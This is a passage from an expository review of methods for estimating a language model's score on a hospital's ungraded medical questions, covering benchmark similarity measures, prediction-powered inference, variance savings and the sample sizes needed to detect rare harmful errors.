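As before, σ is the logistic function. Suppose a model has a strength of 1 and two questions each have an easiness of 0. If one question is 0.5 away from the model on the map and the other is 2 away, the model's chances of answering them correctly are σ(0.5) = 62% and σ(−1) = 27%. Questions that are close together on the map favour the same models, after allowing for model strength and question easiness.

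Such questions often had the same correct answer rather than testing the same skill. For example, the 250 questions in a task called Navigation formed two separate groups. The correct answer was "No" for all 145 questions in one group and "Yes" for all 105 in the other. A model that tends to answer "Yes" would do well on the second group and badly on the first, however good it was at navigation. Luo and colleagues point out that the questions with different answers might also differ in content.

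The scoring method affects this grouping. In a separate test of 18 models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, a model's answer was taken to be either the label (such as A or B) or the full answer text to which it gave the highest probability. Questions with the same correct option grouped together more strongly when answers were scored by label. The hospital wants written answers, so information about a model's preference for certain labels would not be useful to it.

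Such preferences can matter even when total scores are close. Two versions of Mistral 7B answered 109 and 113 of the same 250 questions correctly, but one did about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. These effects partly cancel in a full test where each label is correct equally often, but they may not among five neighbours chosen by response pattern, because all five could have the same correct answer. An evaluator who uses such neighbours should check that their correct answers vary.

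### Text patterns that track scores

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, looked for ordinary text on which models' perplexity predicts how they will do on a benchmark. Perplexity is low when a model gives the actual next word in a text a high probability, which suggests that the model was trained on similar text.

They compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks in three steps:

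1. They took about 8.45 billion tokens from large text collections, each with the text before it, and measured every model's perplexity on each token.
2. For each benchmark, they kept roughly the 1% of tokens whose perplexities best tracked the models' scores.
3. They added these tokens one at a time to a formula that predicts the scores, and stopped when another token no longer improved it enough to justify the added complexity.

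The tokens in the final formula are the benchmark's signature. Two benchmarks overlap if models with low perplexity on one signature also tend to have low perplexity on the other. The researchers first standardise each model's perplexities so models with high perplexity on everything do not dominate the comparison.

The researchers also measured how similar the benchmarks' questions were in meaning and how similarly the benchmarks ranked models. The correlations between rankings were uniformly high, while similarity in meaning stayed within a narrow middle range. Similarity in meaning therefore varied too little to help much in predicting which benchmarks would have similar results. The range may be narrow partly because the researchers joined many questions into one text before embedding them, which blurs differences between questions.

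The ranking correlations depended partly on question format, such as multiple-choice or true-or-false. Wu and colleagues found that signatures were less affected by format and showed clearer differences. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks overlapped substantially, much as they did in the rankings that Desai and colleagues studied. Programming benchmarks were the most distinct, while benchmarks on culture and the humanities had little in common even with each other. Some benchmarks meant to test logic seemed to measure how well models follow instructions.

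With so many tokens and only 32 models, some tokens will match a benchmark by chance. Even if every token were unrelated to the benchmark, on the order of 100,000 of them would have a Kendall's tau of at least 0.5 with its scores. A signature can therefore contain tokens that have little to do with the benchmark. Finding a signature also requires many models' scores on the target, so the hospital could not use this method for its untested questions.

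### Using examples from one task to help with another

*BENTO* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures how relevant one task is to another by giving a model a few solved examples from the first and then asking it questions from the second. Suppose a model gets 54% of nutrition questions right after examples from medicine, 50% after examples from law, and 46% after examples from algebra. Subtracting the average of 50% gives relevance scores of +4, 0 and −4 points, and removes the effect of how hard the nutrition questions are.

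Repeating this for every pair gives each task a list of scores for how much its examples help with each other task. Tasks with similar lists count as similar. Among the 57 subjects in MMLU, three history subjects formed one group, as expected, but professional law was grouped with biology and nutrition. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method picks up aspects of a task's structure that aren't apparent from its name. If so, the similarity may not reflect shared knowledge.

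They used the measure to shrink benchmarks. They chose a few tasks so that every task in the collection was as similar as possible to at least one of them, and used the average score on the chosen tasks to estimate the full score. With three of MMLU's 57 subjects, the estimates for nine models were off by 1.1 points on average and 3.8 at most. With about 5% of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the estimates for eight models were off by 2.3 points on average and 6.0 at most.

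These estimates assume that the tasks are about equally difficult, which is more plausible within one collection than between a public exam and the hospital's questions. Because the method subtracts each task's average, it can also treat an easy task and a hard one as similar.

BENTO needs only one model to measure relevance, unlike Vygotsky distance and benchmark signatures. But it needs reference answers for some target questions. If the hospital wrote answers for 100 questions and tested examples from 57 source subjects, the model would have to produce 5,700 answers, and a person or program would have to grade them all.

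### Fine-grained abilities in mathematics

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines ability labels with model results. It divides mathematics into 35 abilities, including areas of knowledge such as algebra and skills such as solving problems in several steps. A language model labels which abilities each question needs, and experts review the list of abilities and check a tenth of the labels. A neural network then uses the results of 41 models to learn each model's level on each ability and each question's difficulty. A higher level on an ability can never lower the predicted chance of success.

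The average AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 when the researchers predicted answers to unseen questions from the same benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 across benchmarks. The small drop is encouraging, but the three benchmarks are closely related. Two are the mathematics sections of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that reuses some of its questions. The third, MATH500, contains competition problems. The researchers also applied the method to physics, chemistry and computer science, but used a separate list of abilities for each subject.

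These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.747 for demand ratings on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues calculated AUC separately for each language model, so knowing which models are strong could not raise it. If a single AUC covers all 41 models, a predictor can do fairly well just by giving strong models higher chances of success.

Ability estimates also need enough questions. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those, Spearman's rho between the models' estimated levels was above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. To do the same for medicine, a hospital would need its own list of abilities and enough source questions for each one. It would also need a way to estimate the difficulty of its questions, because the method learns difficulty from models' results.

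### What each measure needs

Only text embeddings and demand profiles can work from the hospital's questions alone:

| Measure | Information needed about the target | Main cost | Evidence on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | The questions | One embedding per question | AUC of 0.480 on held-out benchmarks, with old word vectors |
| Demand profiles | The questions | 19 numbers per question from a language model | AUC of 0.747 on held-out benchmarks, with larger drops for reasoning models |
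| Vygotsky distance | Several models' scores | Testing those models on the target | Predictions only for other tasks in the same collection |
| Response-pattern map | Many models' results on each question | Testing many models on the target | Groups may reflect shared answers instead of skills |
| Benchmark signatures | Many models' scores | Those tests, plus perplexities on billions of tokens | Comparisons among 89 benchmarks that models had already taken |
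| BENTO | Reference answers to some questions | One model's answers after examples from each source task | Small errors within a collection, but no test on a separate domain |
| Fine-grained abilities | Ability labels and difficulty estimates | An expert-reviewed list of abilities and many models' results on source questions | AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 between closely related mathematics benchmarks |

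## Checking and correcting the estimate with a few graded target items

The hospital can first test its prediction method on benchmarks where it already knows the model's scores, which requires no grading. Clinicians then grade the model's answers to a small random sample of the hospital's own questions, and the hospital uses their grades to correct the estimate.

### Rehearsing on the source pool

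The rehearsal is a held-out benchmark test that the hospital repeats for each benchmark in its pool:

1. It removes one whole benchmark from the pool.
2. It removes near-duplicates of that benchmark's questions from the other benchmarks.
3. It predicts the model's score on the removed benchmark, using the embedding model, k and relevance filter that it plans to use for its own questions.
4. It compares the error with that of simpler predictions, such as the model's average over the remaining benchmarks.
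5. It restores the pool and moves on to the next benchmark.

The second step matters because benchmarks can share questions. MMLU-Pro reuses some MMLU questions, so if MMLU stayed in the pool, the nearest neighbour of an MMLU-Pro question could be the same question. The hospital's private questions have no such copies, so the rehearsal would make the method look better than it is. A search for shared strings of words finds exact copies, and reading the pairs with the highest cosine similarity can reveal reworded ones.

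These invented results are for one model and five benchmarks of equal size:

| Removed benchmark | Actual score | Predicted from neighbours | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 78 | 74 | 67 |
| Drug interactions | 61 | 72 | 71 |
| Law | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| Physics | 52 | 63 | 73 |
| Reading | 88 | 80 | 64 |

The mean absolute error is 7.6 points for neighbours and 14 for the plain average, so neighbours are clearly useful here. For a fair test, the hospital should also try the other baselines, such as randomly chosen source items. The errors from neighbours range from 8 points too low to 11 too high, so the hospital can use the rehearsal to estimate how large the error might be on its own questions, but not its direction.

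If the hospital uses the rehearsal to choose k, it should measure the final error on benchmarks it didn't use to make that choice. Otherwise the error will look too small. It may still look too small even then, because the hospital's questions may differ more from public benchmarks than those benchmarks differ from each other, and because the model may have memorised answers to public questions.

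### Correcting the average error

Next, the hospital draws 100 of its 2,000 questions at random, and clinicians grade the model's answers without seeing the predictions. Suppose the neighbours predict a score of 0.72 over all 2,000 questions. On the 100 graded questions, they predict 0.71, but the model scores only 0.58. The neighbours are 0.13 too high on the graded questions, so the hospital subtracts 0.13 from the overall prediction:

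corrected score = 0.72 − (0.71 − 0.58) = 0.59

The same calculation in a different order shows what the neighbours contribute:

corrected score = 0.58 + (0.72 − 0.71) = 0.59

The corrected score is the score on the graded sample plus a small adjustment. Judging by the neighbours, the 100 graded questions are slightly harder than the full set, so the adjustment raises the score by one point. Adding 20 points to every prediction would not change the corrected score.

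The corrected estimate is right on average over repeated random samples, however bad the predictions are, but the estimate from any single sample can still be wrong. With 100 graded answers and a score near 58%, the plain average has a standard error of 4.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends almost 10 points in each direction. The hospital can be fairly sure that this model scores below 80%, but it can't tell whether the score is closer to 50% or 65%.

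### Origins in survey statistics

Machine-learning researchers call this correction prediction-powered inference, a name Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians described in 1976. The statisticians had some information about everyone in a population but could question only a sample, so they predicted everyone's answer and then used the sample to correct the predictions.

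A later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a scaling factor, λ:

corrected score = 0.58 + λ × (0.72 − 0.71)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the neighbours. Mozer shows that this version also has a counterpart in survey statistics, the generalized regression estimator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

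### What the correction requires

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original method requires the graded questions to come from the same population as the ungraded ones, which random selection ensures. Suppose the neighbours' predictions are 5 points too high on short questions and 20 points too high on long ones. If busy clinicians grade only short questions, the hospital will subtract 5 points from the predictions for all questions, and grading more short questions will not correct the remaining error on long ones.

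The predictions must also be independent of the grades used to correct them. If the hospital tries ten values of k and keeps the one that best fits the 100 grades, the prediction errors on those questions will tend to be smaller than on the other 1,900. The correction could then be too small and the confidence interval too narrow. The hospital can avoid this by choosing k in the rehearsal.

It may still want to add the graded questions to the source pool, since a few labelled items improved the choice of models in the HELM test. To do so, it can divide the 100 questions into five groups of 20 and predict each group's results from the original pool and the other 80 graded questions, so no question helps to predict its own result.

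Each model also needs its own correction. Suppose the predictions are 15 points too high for model A and 5 points too high for model B. If the hospital subtracts the same amount from both, the gap between the models will still be wrong by 10 points. Mozer derives this kind of bias for experiments that compare two groups of people, and shows that a larger graded sample does not reduce it.

If part of the target set has no good neighbours, the hospital can sample that part separately, which replaces a wide range of possible scores with a measurement. Suppose 30% of its questions concern local procedures that the benchmark tasks don't cover. It could grade 60 randomly chosen questions from the covered part and 40 from the uncovered part, and set λ to 0 for the uncovered part. If the estimates are 0.62 and 0.45, the overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.57.

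### How much grading neighbours save

The saving depends on r, the correlation between predicted and actual success across the target questions. Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of the actual results, σ_f that of the predictions, and n the number of graded questions. If there are many more ungraded questions than graded ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

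This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y / σ_f. Substituting that value gives:

variance = (σ_Y² / n) × (1 − r²)

The first factor is the variance of the plain average of the graded sample. The neighbours therefore reduce the variance by a share r², which has the same effect as multiplying the number of graded answers by 1 / (1 − r²). For 100 graded answers and a score of 0.58, this gives:

| Correlation r | Standard error in points | Graded answers needed for the same precision without neighbours |
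|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 278 |

Using neighbours improves the estimate as much as grading about 4% more answers at r = 0.2, and about 56% more at r = 0.6. At $29.50 for each clinician-written rubric, the cost Shah and colleagues reported, the four extra questions at r = 0.2 would cost about $120. Grading them would be simpler than building a retrieval system. The 56 extra questions at r = 0.6 would cost about $1,650, so retrieval could be worthwhile if the hospital tests many models or question sets. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) expresses the same result as a reduction of roughly r² in the number of graded items needed, which is 4% at r = 0.2 and 36% at r = 0.6.

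Predictions from neighbours probably can't reach a correlation of 0.6 on an unfamiliar target. The demand ratings in the previous section had an AUC of 0.747 on new benchmarks. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model gets half of the questions right, that AUC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Using predictions with that correlation would help about as much as grading 22% more answers.

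The scaling factor λ matters most when r is low. Suppose r is 0.2 and σ_f is 0.25, a plausible spread for averages of five neighbours. The best λ is then 0.39. Using λ = 1 makes the variance 5% higher than using no neighbours at all, which is equivalent to the hospital losing five of its graded answers.

Estimating λ from the graded sample also adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the scaled correction beats the plain average only if r exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 graded items and 0.24 with 20. Right-or-wrong grades are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same grades to estimate both λ and the score can make confidence intervals too narrow. They recommend estimating λ on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping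 the halves and averaging the two results. The hospital could instead take λ from the rehearsal, which keeps the estimate unbiased, though that λ may not be the best one for its own questions.

A language model that grades answers, called a judge, could give better predictions than neighbours, but the gain is still limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when both the true grades and the judge's grades are either right or wrong, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can gain more than a factor of 1 / (1 − r²). They also show that this factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, the possible gain with right-or-wrong grades stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest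 judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

A judge that often agrees with human graders may not reduce the grading needed, either. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge approves 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with the true grade 86% of the time, but its approval has zero correlation with whether an answer is right, so using it saves no grading.

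### A comparison of 11 methods

Other researchers try to reduce the amount of grading needed by using earlier models' results on the same questions. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from a small number of items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models.

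One of the simplest methods draws items at random and fits a regression that predicts a model's full score from its results on those items. Researchers fit the regression on earlier models, for which they know both, and then apply it to the new model's results. Other methods choose the items more carefully or estimate each item's difficulty.

In one test, the researchers split the models at random into earlier and new ones. In another, they used the weakest half as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The table gives average errors in points for five of the methods. GP-IRT combines estimates of question difficulty and model ability with results on representative items.

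| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 100 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random draws | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

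Among similar models, regression on random items had a much smaller error than the plain average. Searching through 10,000 draws for the best items reduced that error only slightly. But when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones, the regression's error with 50 items was about three times that of the plain average. Even with 200 items, it was 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Adding items reduces random noise but does not remove the bias that comes from fitting the regression to weaker models.

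The corrected estimator was the only method that beat the plain average overall in both tests. It predicts the new model's result on each item from the earlier models' results on that item, then applies the correction described above with λ = 1. With stronger models and 50 items, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but reduced the error by only 12.6% on average. With 200 items, it reduced the error by 2.3%.

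Zhang and colleagues state that a plain average of twice as many items beats every other method, even among similar models. Their average results support this for stronger models, where the plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and the corrected estimator with 50 items had an error of 4.0 points. Among similar models, however, several methods with 50 items matched or beat the plain average of 100.

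### Using earlier models' results and answers

The corrected estimator can save more grading when the earlier results are informative. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) arranges scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. It fills in a new model's missing scores from patterns in the earlier models' rows, then corrects the average with the new model's graded answers. Across five benchmarks, confidence intervals were over 20% narrower on average when graders had scored only a small share of the questions. A 20% reduction corresponds to an r of about 0.6, well above what text neighbours are likely to provide. Filling in the scores without the correction sometimes gave larger errors than ignoring the earlier models.

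In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) use the wording of the earlier models' answers. They embed every model's answers to a few questions and place models with similar answers close together on an eight-dimensional map. A linear formula then predicts a model's full score from its position. The new model has to answer those questions, but nobody has to grade its answers.

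To make the test harder, Helm and colleagues removed all models of the new model's family, such as every version of Llama, before making a prediction. The table gives their average errors in points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Method | 1 question | 4 questions | 16 questions | 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the earlier models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
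| New model's score on the chosen questions | 42.9 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Prediction from cached answers | 11.7 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Cached answers helped a great deal with up to 16 questions but hardly at all with 64. On competition mathematics, the prediction from 64 questions had an error of 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for simply scoring the answers. The approach may be less accurate for a model much stronger than all the earlier ones.

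The method requires the earlier models' answers to the same questions and their full scores on the target set. A hospital with a new question set has neither. But if it had tested 20 models on the full set last year and kept their answers, it could use the method to quickly check each new version.

### How much testing a decision needs

Neighbours are enough for a shortlist if they ranked similar models better than simple averages did in the rehearsal. The hospital should look at errors in the predicted gaps between models, not in the scores themselves. If the predicted gaps were wrong by at most 10 points in the rehearsal, the hospital could drop a model predicted to trail the leader by 18 points, but should keep one predicted to trail by 5. A mistake does little harm if the models left on the list are good enough.

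A graded sample is necessary when the hospital needs an actual score or has to choose between close finalists. The finalists should answer the same questions. Suppose two models would score 70% and 60%. The standard error of the gap is 6.7 points if each model answers a different set of 100 questions, but falls to 4.7 if both answer the same 100 and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

A score close to the hospital's minimum requires a larger sample. Suppose a model scores 83% and the hospital requires 80%. To get a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points without using neighbours, the hospital needs about 460 graded answers if it cares only about these 2,000 questions, and about 600 if those questions represent ones that staff will ask in the future.

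When rare failures could cause serious harm, only a full test is enough. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers. A random sample of 100 answers has about a 37% chance of containing none of these failures (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A hospital testing the model would need to grade about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Scores on similar benchmarks can't replace this test, because estimates based on them are usually off by much more than one percentage point, and benchmarks usually count dangerous and harmless mistakes the same way.

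Grading all 2,000 answers would reveal about 20 such failures and the questions that caused them. But if a failure occurs on average once in 2,000 answers, even the full test would miss it about 37% of the time. To find failures that rare, the hospital would need to write extra questions designed to provoke them, and grade those questions separately so that they do not distort the overall score.
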